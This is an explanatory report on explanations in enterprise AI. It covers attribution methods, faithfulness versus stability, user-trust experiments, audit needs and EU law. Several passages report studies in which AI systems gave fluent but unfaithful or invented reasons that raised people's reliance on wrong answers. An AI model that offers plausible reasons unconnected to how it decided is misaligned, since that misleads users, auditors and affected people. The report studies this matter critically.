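# Explanations and user trust in enterprise AI: the gap between explanation accuracy and explanation stability

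## What does it mean to explain an automated decision?

Banks, insurers, employers and software companies use machine-learning models to screen credit applications, sort staff records, route support tickets and flag compliance cases. Many of these systems show an explanation next to the output, which is a statement of what led to that output. An explanation may be highlighted words, ranked factors or a written reason. The field that studies how to produce and check explanations is called explainable AI.

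Suppose a company runs every incoming payment request through a compliance model. The model flags a record containing the line "Vendor requests urgent payment to new account", and the screen highlights the word "urgent". A clerk corrects a misspelling elsewhere in the record, and the model runs again. The record is still flagged, but the highlight is now on "new". Although nothing about the payment has changed, the clerk has seen two different reasons for the same decision, and an auditor who later opens the log will find both.

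### Who reads the reasons

The clerk wants to know what to check, and the highlighted word affects what they check even when the flag is the same. If "urgent" is highlighted, the clerk might ask who is pressing for speed and why. If "new" is highlighted, the clerk might phone the vendor to confirm the bank details.

By contrast, the vendor whose payment the flag delays wants a reason they can understand, dispute or act on, and so does a person who has been refused a loan. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements (BIS) paper on financial regulation, suggests that a layperson may get more from a counterfactual than from a technical account. A counterfactual gives the smallest change that would have altered the outcome. For example, the bank would have granted the mortgage if the applicant's average debt had been 15% lower.

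An internal auditor has to check, across many records, whether similar cases get similar reasons and whether the logged reason matches what drove the model's decision. A regulator needs to know whether the model as a whole complies with the rules and whether it discriminates, and no single highlight can show that. In August 2025 the BIS Innovation Hub launched Project Noor with the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority to prototype explanation tools for bank supervision, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's bulletin *BIS Innovation Hub launches Project Noor to explain AI models* (2025).

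For some years, the main readers of explanations were engineers. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) found through interviews that engineers and data scientists mostly used explanations to audit models before release, and that organisations seldom showed them to end users. An engineer who sees an odd highlight can rerun the method, try other inputs and look at the training data, but a clerk who sees one highlighted word on a screen can do none of this. Later papers describe a wider readership. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025), which deals with the EU's AI Act, adopts a 2021 scheme with five groups: users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) also mentions managers, who use explanations to justify a system's output to customers. A convincing reason can serve that purpose even if it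 isn't the true one.

### Highlights, factors and written reasons

Word highlights suit free text such as tickets, notes and payment requests, while ranked factors suit records made of fields. In an example that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues take from insurance supervisors, an insurer might tell a customer that driving history had 40% of the influence on the premium, the type of vehicle 30% and location 20%. Both forms rest on feature attribution, which gives each word or data field a score for its influence on the output. A highlight leaves out most of these scores, so the clerk sees one coloured word and cannot tell how close the next word came.

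A written reason is a sentence or two, such as "Flagged because the vendor wants a fast transfer to an unfamiliar account". A separate program can write it, or the language model that made the decision can, in which case it is called a self-explanation. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) points out that a program trained on explanations written by people learns to produce text that people find convincing. Nothing in that training guarantees that the text is connected to what the decision model computed.

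### Three ways to score a word

The simplest attribution method is leave-one-out. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) applied it to neural networks that judged the tone of film reviews. The model runs once on the full text, then once more for each word, with only that word removed. A word's score is the model's confidence in its original label on the full text minus its confidence in that same label without the word.

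Suppose the compliance model flags the payment request with a confidence of 0.90, and the three most influential words come out like this:

| Word removed | Confidence without it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| urgent | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| new | 0.71 | 0.19 |
| payment | 0.82 | 0.08 |

The highlight goes to "urgent", by a margin of 0.01. A score near zero would mean that the flag did not depend on the word. Scores can also be negative, meaning that the model becomes more confident when the word is removed. Li and colleagues found many negative scores and used them to trace mistakes. One unfavourable review called a film flat but one of its performances "revelatory", and erasing that word helped the network recognise the review as unfavourable. Their scores measured the change for the correct label, which researchers know on a test set. A company running a live system does not know the correct label,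 so it has to use the predicted one. *AISA* (2026), a safety assistant for highway construction, does this with written narratives and treats the scores as exploratory.

Leave-one-out never removes two words together, so it can underestimate their importance. If either "urgent" or "new" would be enough on its own to trigger a flag, removing one changes little because the other still triggers it. Both words therefore get low scores, even though together they determine the outcome.

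*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presents LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a method designed to work with any classifier. For the payment request, LIME makes many copies, each missing a random selection of words, and runs the model on them. It then fits a simple linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The linear model adds up a fixed amount for each word present and is limited to a handful of words. These amounts are the explanation. They describe the model's behaviour near this one record and may be quite wrong for others. The paper demonstrates LIME on a classifier that sorted internet posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host", which could not be seen from the accuracy figure.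 "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

SHAP is based on the game theory problem of dividing a payout fairly among players who earned it jointly. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) treats the features as the players and the model's output as the payout. The method adds features one at a time, records how much each changes the output, and averages that change over every possible order. Suppose the confidence falls to 0.40 when "urgent" and "new" are both missing and the other words stay in place. If "urgent" is added first, the confidence rises from 0.40 to 0.71, a gain of 0.31. If it is added after "new", the confidence rises from 0.70 to 0.90, a gain of 0.20. The average is 0.255. For "new", the two gains are 0.30 and 0.19, and the average is 0.245. The two scores add up to 0.50, the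 full rise from 0.40 to 0.90, whereas the leave-one-out scores for the same words add up to only 0.39. The number of combinations doubles with every feature. Seven words give 128 and thirty data fields give more than a billion, so in practice SHAP usually estimates the averages from a sample.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing the output among the features satisfies three conditions. The scores must add up to the output, measured from a base value. A missing feature must get a score of zero. And if a model changes so that a feature contributes more, its score must not fall. The proof assumes that someone has already decided what "missing" means. A word can be deleted from a sentence, but most models need some number in the field for an applicant's income, so someone has to choose one, such as zero, the average, or values borrowed from other applicants. *Local Additive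 Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys these choices and concludes that no attribution method is free of assumptions. It cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The explanation a user sees on a screen, such as "urgent", therefore depends partly on the choices of whoever configured the method.

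### What black-box access rules out

The company in the example may not own its compliance model. It may send text to a supplier's service and get back a label and a confidence score, without being able to inspect the model's internals. This is called black-box access. It is common, and it leaves firms knowing less about the tools they use. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in which half of the respondents said they only partly understood the AI they used, because third parties had supplied the models.

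Black-box access rules out attribution methods that use gradients or attention weights, because a supplier's interface provides neither. Gradients measure how sensitively the output responds to tiny changes in each input, and computing them requires the model's internal parameters. Attention weights are the weights a language model assigns to words as it processes them. Leave-one-out, LIME and Kernel SHAP, the general version of SHAP, need only queries, though faster versions of SHAP do use internals. Leave-one-out also needs a confidence figure. If the service returns only a label, the method can detect an input's effect only when removing that input changes the label.

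The cost of a query depends on the kind of model. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study from the business-software company Workday, describes many organisations as moving from encoder classifiers to newer decoder LLMs. An encoder classifier is a smaller model, such as BERT or RoBERTa, that an organisation trains to assign labels and that outputs a probability for each label directly. A decoder LLM is a large text-generating model, such as Llama or Qwen, that is instructed to classify the text. The probability of each label comes from how likely the model is to produce that label as its next word. The encoders in the study have 110 to 125 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the decoders have 7 to 70 billion. Leave-one-out works on both and takes one query for the full text plus one for each word,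 so the seven-word payment line takes eight queries and a long personnel file could take thousands. Zhang and colleagues consider this too expensive, in many cases, for explaining every live decision, but well suited to testing before launch and to selective audits.

### Faithful, plausible, stable

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what drove the model's output. The highlight on "urgent" is faithful if that word contributed most to the flag. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person. The highlight is plausible to anyone with fraud training, because fraudsters often rush their victims, and it would be just as plausible if the word had no effect on the model's output.

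Jacovi and Goldberg, whose definitions of plausibility and faithfulness are standard, call it dangerous to confuse the two. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful reason for it. They also describe an imaginary system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. People would do better with this system than without it, because highlighted punctuation would make them doubt the answer. Yet the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached any answer. So neither a reader's approval nor an improvement in the reader's work is evidence that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg add that a perfectly faithful explanation is probably impossible, since any explanation simplifies, and that faithfulness should be treated as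 a matter of degree. Recent work such as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) uses the same definitions and also treats faithfulness as a matter of degree.

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), states the same idea officially. It sets out four principles: a system should supply reasons, its audience should be able to understand them, they should be accurate, and the system should operate only within the limits of its design and when it is confident enough. The third principle, "explanation accuracy", requires that an explanation "correctly reflects the reason for generating the output". Phillips and colleagues distinguish this from decision accuracy, which is whether the output was right. If the vendor in the payment request really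 did change banks and needs the money by Friday, the flag was a mistake, but "urgent" may still faithfully explain why the model raised it. An auditor needs that kind of explanation to find the cause of false alarms.

Stability, which many authors call robustness, is how little an explanation changes when the input changes in ways that should not matter. In business records, these changes are routine noise such as typos, rewording, reordering, rounding, stray clicks and missing fields. The explanation in the payment case was not stable. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) argue in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* that stability matters in practice because people assume an explanation for one input also holds for inputs that look similar to them, and may act wrongly if it does not. They also complain that different papers call the same property robustness, stability or fidelity.

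That last usage treats two properties as one, and the argument for doing so relies on an assumption that can fail. Jacovi and Goldberg describe the common working assumption that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if it reasons about them in similar ways. If so, a method that gives different explanations for two nearly identical records must have got at least one of them wrong. But with scores as close as 0.20 and 0.19, correcting the typo could easily have tipped the model from relying slightly more on "urgent" to relying slightly more on "new". Both highlights would then be faithful, but the clerk would be just as puzzled.

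Researchers began to study unstable explanations in earnest around 2018, starting with images. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) searched for tiny changes to a photograph that would alter the explanation but not the predicted label, and they found them for every method they tried. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) showed in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* that random noise could also make explanations unstable. When they added it to images of handwritten digits, the explanations shifted considerably while the model's confidence barely changed. LIME was among the worst affected, along with occlusion, a counterpart of leave-one-out that covers up patches of an image. Research on text came later, partly because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount as a pixel can. Zhang and colleagues' test of typos and rewording, designed with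 companies' own uses in mind, dates only from 2026.

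## Do explanations lead users to trust AI, and should they?

Companies often add explanations because they believe users will not trust an AI system without them. The clerk in the payment example sees many flags a day and cannot redo the model's analysis. If the screen shows only a flag, the clerk can only accept or ignore it, whereas a highlighted word gives them something to check. If the system never gives a reason, the clerk may stop paying attention to it, and then even a very accurate model is of little use to the company.

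In *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, Visser, Peters and colleagues (2025) describe the popular idea that explainability raises trust as an assumption, and the relationship between explainability and trust as far from settled.

Workplace surveys show a demand for reasons. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) reports on an OECD survey of more than 6,000 firms in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States, which asked mid-level managers about software that takes over part of a manager's job, such as monitoring or evaluating staff. The managers thought that these tools often improved their decisions. However, 27% complained that they could not easily follow the tools' logic, according to *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, a summary by TUAC, the trade unions' advisory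 committee to the OECD. Slightly more, 28%, said it was unclear who was accountable for the software's decisions.

Even so, opaque logic had not kept firms from adopting the tools, which were already common in most of the six countries. Explanations are also not the only way to win people over. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces* suggests that consulting workers about a new tool can increase acceptance of it.

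### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Whether explanations "increase trust" depends on what researchers measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives the common definitions of trust as a willingness to give the benefit of the doubt and of reliance as a willingness to depend on someone or something. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire, which yields stated trust. They measure actual reliance from behaviour, such as how often people's final answers match the system's, or how often people drop their own first answer for the system's.

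Neither measure shows whether people rely on the system appropriately, which means following it when it is right and not when it is wrong. Suppose the compliance model raises 100 flags, of which 80 are justified. A clerk who upholds all 100 makes 20 mistakes. A clerk who upholds 80 at random follows the model as often as it is right, but on average upholds 16 false flags and dismisses 16 justified ones. To do better than either, a clerk has to tell the justified flags from the false ones, and explanations are supposed to help with that.

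### Persuasive reasons for wrong answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested this with 308 adults in the United States. Participants answered factual questions with the help of a fictional AI system called Theta, whose responses the researchers had prepared in advance with ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity. The questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, each had two possible answers. In a pilot test, fewer than half of the people had answered each question correctly without help.

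Each participant answered eight questions. Theta was right on four and wrong on four, but nobody told the participants this. Within each set of four, one response contained only the answer, one added an explanation, one added three links to sources, and one added both. Participants could open the links but were not supposed to search the web themselves.

ChatGPT wrote short paragraphs of supporting facts, such as population figures, for both right and wrong answers. These paragraphs gave reasons to believe an answer but did not describe how the model had reached it, so the experiment shows how plausible reasons affect readers, whether or not those reasons are faithful.

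| Theta's response | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column averages participants' accuracy on the questions Theta got right and their accuracy on those it got wrong. Without sources, an explanation raised agreement with correct answers from 67.2% to 78.2% and with wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. Even without an explanation, participants agreed more with wrong answers than with correct ones, probably because the questions were chosen to be hard, and the wrong answers to them tended to sound more likely.

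When Theta gave an explanation without sources, participants rated its justification almost the same for right answers (5.52 out of 7) as for wrong ones (5.51). An explanation for a wrong answer also made them more confident in their own final answer, and it cut the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65% to 28%. 28 participants commented that they had gone against Theta when it gave no explanation, and one said that the lack of one made the answer "too hard to trust". These comments support the claim that people resist a tool that gives no reasons, but in this experiment Theta was wrong just as often when it gave reasons as when it didn't.

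Sources shown without an explanation raised agreement with correct answers from 67.2% to 73.4% and lowered agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2%. Links let readers check an answer against something the AI system did not write, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a link reached the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not. The participants who opened links may have been more careful anyway, and the links were all real and relevant, unlike many that AI systems supply. Adding an explanation to the sources raised agreement with wrong answers to 76.9%, close to the 78.2% seen with neither.

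The best choice for a company depends on how often its system is right. If people agreed at the same rates with a system that was right 90% of the time, they would be correct in 72% of cases with explanations alone, 69% with sources alone and 63% with neither. Explanations would lead to more correct decisions than sources if the system was right more than about 75% of the time. The gain would come entirely from people accepting correct answers more often, and someone who accepted every answer would be correct even more often, 90% of the time. Of the 100 errors the system would make in 1,000 cases, people would catch 22 with the bare answer, 17 with an explanation and 32 with sources. If the company relies on a person to catch errors, explanations of this kind make that person worse at it, even though overall accuracy rises.

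### Faithful, random and invented reasons

Word highlights like the clerk's are less persuasive than a paragraph of argument. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) analysed responses from 286 people who sorted tweets into offensive and inoffensive. Each participant labelled 15 tweets alone, then saw the same tweets with labels from one of three classifiers, which were 97%, 76% and 3% accurate (the last was trained on reversed labels). Some participants saw no highlights, some saw the four words that most influenced the classifier, and some saw four random words. The classifiers reproduced their original labels at least 97% of the time when given only the most influential words, and 72% to 77% of the time when given only the random ones.

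Highlights never raised participants' stated trust. On a five-point scale, the classifier with 97% accuracy scored 3.0 without highlights and 2.7 with either faithful or random ones. The 76% classifier scored 2.6 without highlights and with faithful ones, but 2.2 with random ones. The 3% classifier scored about 2 in every condition. Accuracy therefore affected trust more than explanations did, although participants did notice something wrong when a classifier that made visible mistakes also highlighted senseless words.

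Participants who saw faithful highlights reported less trust than those who saw none, but they were more likely to adopt the classifier's mistakes. When the 97%-accurate classifier was wrong and a participant had been right, those who saw faithful highlights switched to the wrong label 36% of the time, compared with 17% for random highlights and 6% for none. However, a classifier that accurate makes only about one mistake in 15 tweets, so each participant had roughly one chance to be misled, and Papenmeier and colleagues call their measure of behaviour ambiguous.

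A made-up reason in fluent prose might be harder to spot than random words, which look odd and are easy to distrust. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) tested such reasons, which they call bogus explanations, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*. Their 80 participants guessed whether old Eurovision songs had finished first or last, then saw suggestions from an AI system that was right half the time. For one group, each suggestion came with a reason that ChatGPT had built around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics. With or without these reasons, participants switched to the system's answer only about 8% of the time when it disagreed with them. On a scale from −2 to 2, the median trust score was −0.22 with bogus explanations and −0.55 without. But only 31 people filled in the trust questionnaire, and the difference was not statistically significant, so it remains unclear from this study whether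 invented reasons raise trust.

Participants scrutinised the explanations very little. The instructions said that the system had access only to the artist, country and lyrics, yet some of its explanations praised the singer's delivery. No participant remarked on this, and most of those who commented on the explanations found them at least somewhat plausible.

*Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do* (Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues, 2025) did find that explanations raised stated trust in every format. In the study, 213 people tried to produce a soft-boiled egg by adjusting the settings of a simulated egg cooker, with an AI system suggesting settings that were slightly off. They cooked three eggs with the suggestions alone and then three more with an explanation added, either as a bar chart, a set of rules or a short text. The total score on the same 19-item questionnaire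 that Papenmeier and colleagues had used rose from 58.6 to 61.2, or about 0.14 points per item on a five-point scale. The three formats did not differ significantly.

The share of perfect eggs also rose, from 29% to 54%, which makes the increase in trust hard to interpret. The eggs without explanations always came first, and participants got feedback after every attempt, so practice may account for part of the improvement. The explanations also gave people new advice about which settings to leave alone and what range to use for each of the others. People may have trusted the system more because it had become more useful. Papenmeier and colleagues' results support this interpretation, since their participants trusted the more accurate classifiers more, regardless of the highlights.

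### When do people look at the reason?

People can check an explanation only if they read it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), 283 people predicted whether university students would drop out. They made a first choice, saw a suggestion from an AI system that was right 73% of the time, and then made a final choice. The researchers hid an instruction to pick the wrong answer inside one explanation, and 87% of the participants shown this explanation missed the instruction. The system's suggestion in that case matched everyone's first choice, so they had little reason to read on. Across the study, people spent about half as long on their final choice when the system agreed with them as when it disagreed.

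The result matters for an office like the clerk's, where most outputs look reasonable. When users expect a decision, they will mostly skip the explanation, even if it exposes a bad reason. For example, if a model keeps flagging foreign vendors because of their names, and the clerk already finds foreign vendors suspicious, the clerk may never notice that the name is highlighted.

When the system disagreed with participants, highlighting the relevant data had no significant effect on whether they switched to its answer. Presenting the same information as text made them much more likely to switch, especially if they had no experience with AI. These novices switched 76.7% of the time when the system was right and 73.3% of the time when it was wrong. Experienced participants who read the same texts switched 51.1% of the time when it was right and 36.9% when it was wrong. They were somewhat better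 at telling right answers from wrong ones, but they also rejected nearly half of the suggestions that would have corrected them. These breakdowns are exploratory because the researchers had designed the study to answer other questions.

Trust may also affect who reads explanations. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, found that people who trusted the system more tended to use its explanations, while those who trusted it less relied more on the underlying evidence. If that holds in offices, explanations mainly reach the users who least need persuading, and skeptical users would get more from a link to the evidence, such as the vendor's file.

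Some explanations do improve people's choices. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, showed crowd workers pairs of AI-written answers, one of better quality than the other, and asked which they trusted more. The workers then judged the same pairs again with truthful notes attached. A note could include the supporting passages, a topic the answer had left out, or a warning that the answer had no traceable origin. The workers preferred the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without the notes and in 165 with them. Only 21 people took part, and six of them supplied 180 of the 300 comparisons. Readers also had much less to judge for themselves because the notes explicitly described the poorer answer's weakness, which an explanation that only highlights words doesn't do.

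### Averages across many studies

Because experiments differ in their tasks, participants and AI quality, meta-analyses pool them to find the typical effect. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. They conclude that explainability helps build trust but is not the main factor.

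People can trust a system more without making better decisions. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled experiments that measured how well people chose between set options. People given AI advice with explanations did better than people with no AI help by 0.52 standard deviations, a moderate effect, but most of that gain came from the advice. Compared with advice alone, explanations added only 0.09 standard deviations across 7,706 participants. With a gain of that size, the average person who sees explanations does better than about 54% of those who see only the advice, where 50% would mean no difference. The gain was 0.05 and not statistically significant in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, but 0.28 in those with the highest, so weak methods probably inflate the overall figure.

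The kind of explanation made no significant difference either. Feature attributions, counterfactuals and similar past cases all had effects close to zero.

The gains may be so small partly because readers often lack the knowledge to judge the reasons they get. Spillner and colleagues (2023) cite an argument that explanations help only when a person knows enough to recognise a wrong prediction or bad reasoning. A fraud specialist might see at once that "urgent" is a poor reason to flag a hospital's order for blood supplies, but someone in their first week probably would not. Kim and colleagues' participants were in a similar position to the newcomer, since the researchers had picked questions that most people could not answer.

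### Needed for what?

If the claim that users need explanations to trust AI means that they won't adopt a system without them, it has some support but is too strong. Managers in the OECD survey wanted to understand their tools' logic, and some of Kim and colleagues' participants rejected answers that came without reasons. Across many studies, explainability and trust tend to rise together. But firms also adopt opaque tools, and in Papenmeier and colleagues' experiment, participants reported the most trust in an accurate classifier that gave no explanation.

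It can also mean that trust is justified only if users have seen the system's reasons. The usual explanations do little to make trust justified, because they raise reliance on wrong outputs as well as right ones and barely improve decisions. Users can have good grounds for trust without them. If the compliance team reviews a sample of last year's flags and finds that 95% were justified, the clerk has a sound reason to take the next flag seriously, with or without a highlight. But accuracy figures can also raise trust when they shouldn't. Spillner and colleagues cite an experiment in which people performed best when they saw the AI's prediction with a statement of its accuracy, but even a stated accuracy of 50% made them trust it more. Links that people can check and notes that describe weaknesses have shown more promising results.

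Finally, it can mean that people need reasons to contest a decision. None of these experiments tested this, because their participants were all making decisions with an AI system's help and had not been refused a loan or had a payment held up. The case for giving reasons here holds whether or not they raise trust, and it is strongest for people who think the decision is wrong. For example, a vendor whose payment is on hold can send a letter from their bank if they are told that the new account number triggered the flag, and not just that the payment is on hold.

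That only works if the explanation is faithful. If the clerk gives "urgent" as the reason when the model reacted to the new account, the vendor will explain the deadline and leave out the letter that might have released the payment.

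## What do auditors and the law need from an explanation?

The vendor can dispute a flag while the payment is still on hold, but an internal auditor usually opens the file months later, when nobody remembers the case. By then, the logged reason may be the only evidence of why the model flagged the payment. The auditor uses that reason to reconstruct the decision, compare it with similar ones, and check it against company policy. Unfaithful and unstable explanations interfere with these steps in different ways.

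### What an auditor does with a reason

To reconstruct a decision, the auditor runs the logged text of the payment request through the version of the model in use that day and checks that the same flag and highlight appear. Even an unstable explanation can pass this check. If the company kept the exact text, including the typo, and the settings of the explanation method, the rerun will normally highlight "urgent" again. But if the clerk's correction has overwritten the original text, the rerun highlights "new" while the logged highlight is "urgent", and the auditor cannot tell whether somebody fixed a spelling mistake, replaced the model or tampered with the log.

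An unfaithful explanation can also pass a rerun check. A method that picks the wrong word may well pick it again on identical text, so the auditor can confirm that the log is genuine and still have a false account of the decision.

Unstable explanations do the most harm when auditors compare cases. Suppose two vendors send almost identical requests in the same week and the model flags both, one for "urgent" and one for "new". If the explanations are stable, the difference is worth investigating because something in the two records must have affected the model's output, but if they are unstable, it may come from a comma. Instability also makes totals harder to interpret. If the share of flags attributed to urgency falls from 30% in March to 22% in April, fraudsters may have changed their methods, or the company may have installed a spellchecker that changed the explanations by correcting small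 errors in the requests.

An unfaithful explanation can make the same comparison look better than it should. If the model's output depends on foreign vendor names but the explanation method reports "urgent" every time, the auditor sees matching reasons and doesn't investigate further.

The policy check depends mostly on faithfulness. If a company forbids its models to use a vendor's country, an unfaithful explanation can hide that factor in every record, and the audit then clears a model it should have stopped. Instability is less serious for this check. If country and urgency weigh about the same, country will rank first in some records and second in others, and an auditor who reads several hundred logs will find it. But a vendor disputing a single case has only one record, and whether country appears in it may depend on how somebody typed the input.

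Zhang and colleagues argue for stable explanations on the grounds of auditability. They write that auditors of HR triage and financial compliance screening complained about the explanations of encoder classifiers because correcting a typo changed the stated reason for a risk flag. The complaint is real, but the paper doesn't give the number of auditors or cases, so we can't tell how common the problem is.

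An auditor can reconstruct any decision, even if the explanations are unstable, as long as the company stores the exact inputs, model versions and settings. Explanations need to be stable only when auditors compare records. Even then, a stable explanation that doesn't reflect how the model made the decision may be worse than an unstable one, because nothing in the log looks odd enough to investigate.

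### The right to an explanation in EU data protection law

People affected by a decision have rights that do not depend on a company's audit programme. In the EU, many of these rights come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company relying on the contract or consent exception must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

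Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't mention an explanation. Recital 71, in the preamble, mentions one, but a recital creates no duty by itself, and academics argued for years over whether a right to an explanation existed. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) argues that a right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who cannot understand it. It also notes that France and Hungary wrote a right to an explanation into national law.

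On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union clarified much of what the law requires from an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because a credit agency's automated assessment found her creditworthiness insufficient. The Court relied mainly on Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. It held that this includes an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data to reach the result.

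The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer to what extent different data would have led to a different result. A formula or a description of every step of the calculation would not be enough, because she could not be expected to follow either. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must submit the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

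The words "actually applied" effectively require an explanation to be faithful, so a fluent reason unconnected with the calculation would not be enough. The Court did not consider whether an explanation must stay the same after a small edit to the record, but its suggestion about different data makes explanations easier to check. If a lender tells an applicant that €200 more in monthly income would have meant approval, anyone with access to the model can enter the higher income to test the claim.

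The GDPR's rules on automated decisions can still apply when a human makes the final decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice treated the credit score itself as an automated decision where a lender draws strongly on it. However, the GDPR protects only natural persons, so a vendor that is a limited company could not use it to ask why its payment is on hold.

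### What legal experts made of real explanations

State and colleagues tested whether common explanation methods would help people use these rights. They approached about thirty specialists in law and AI, obtained nine valid questionnaires and followed up with six interviews of about half an hour. The specialists acted as in-house legal advisers to an imaginary bank. The bank had turned down two loan applicants using a model that was trained on German credit data and was right about 81% of the time. The model had correctly judged one applicant to be high-risk and was wrong about the other.

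Every participant saw a global SHAP chart, which shows how much each factor matters to the model across many customers. Each also saw two of three explanations of the individual loan decision. The first was a SHAP chart for that applicant. The second, from a method called DiCE, listed changes to the application that would have led to approval. The third, from a method called LORE, gave one rule that led to the refusal and another that would have led to approval.

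None of the explanations satisfied the group. The global chart did worst because it contained nothing about the applicant, and one expert could not see how to build a coherent argument from it. The experts split evenly on whether the individual SHAP chart would let the customer contest the refusal, while a small majority thought DiCE would. One participant thought DiCE "seems great to make a customer happy" but did not help in assessing discrimination. The experts judged both DiCE and the individual SHAP chart inadequate for checking whether a decision was lawful and fair, while opinions on LORE varied.

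An explanation method that lists the changes that would win approval comes close to what the Court of Justice suggested. Such a list may show an applicant how to do better next time without revealing that the model should never have used one of the factors. In two of the interviews, experts wanted the bank to add a justification that gives its grounds for treating a factor as relevant and lawful. No attribution method can supply this, because the justification depends on the bank's reasoning rather than the model's.

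The interviewees broadly preferred plain text combined with pictures. One suggested giving a short reason first, with more detail for those who want it. Another cared more about the bank having an efficient complaints procedure than about customers understanding its rules. The experts wanted to know largely the same things whether or not the model had been right about the applicant.

With nine participants, the study can show how some lawyers reason but not how many agree. Its scenario also assumed that the bank's explanations were faithful to its model. The researchers did not ask participants to compare one method's explanations of two nearly identical records, so the study does not show how lawyers would react if a typo in a record changed the reason given.

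### The AI Act and its moving dates

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems. Annex III lists the uses that count as high-risk, including assessing people's creditworthiness and making decisions about hiring or promotion. Its entry on credit exempts systems that detect financial fraud, and the list does not mention routing support tickets. The payment model in the running example would therefore probably not count as high-risk, but a model that screens loan applicants would.

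Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Where applicable, the instructions must cover the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. The requirement that deployers can interpret the output implies that explanations must be faithful, because a loan officer cannot interpret a score properly from a false account of how the system produced it. The article contains nothing about keeping explanations the same under routine noise.

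It also does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of the Digital Omnibus package, moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The stated reason for the delay is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. When the new dates became law, the European Commission had published only draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

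Systems already in service before the new date are exempt from the rules unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that starts using a credit model in November 2027 could keep it for years without meeting Article 13. Zhang and colleagues advise firms facing audits to replace small encoder classifiers with large decoder LLMs, but this would probably count as a significant change and make the system subject to the full rules.

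Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of certain decisions about them. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The deployer, such as a bank or employer, must provide it, rather than the software supplier. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 does not require the decision to be fully automated, so it can also cover decisions by a loan officer who reads the score first.

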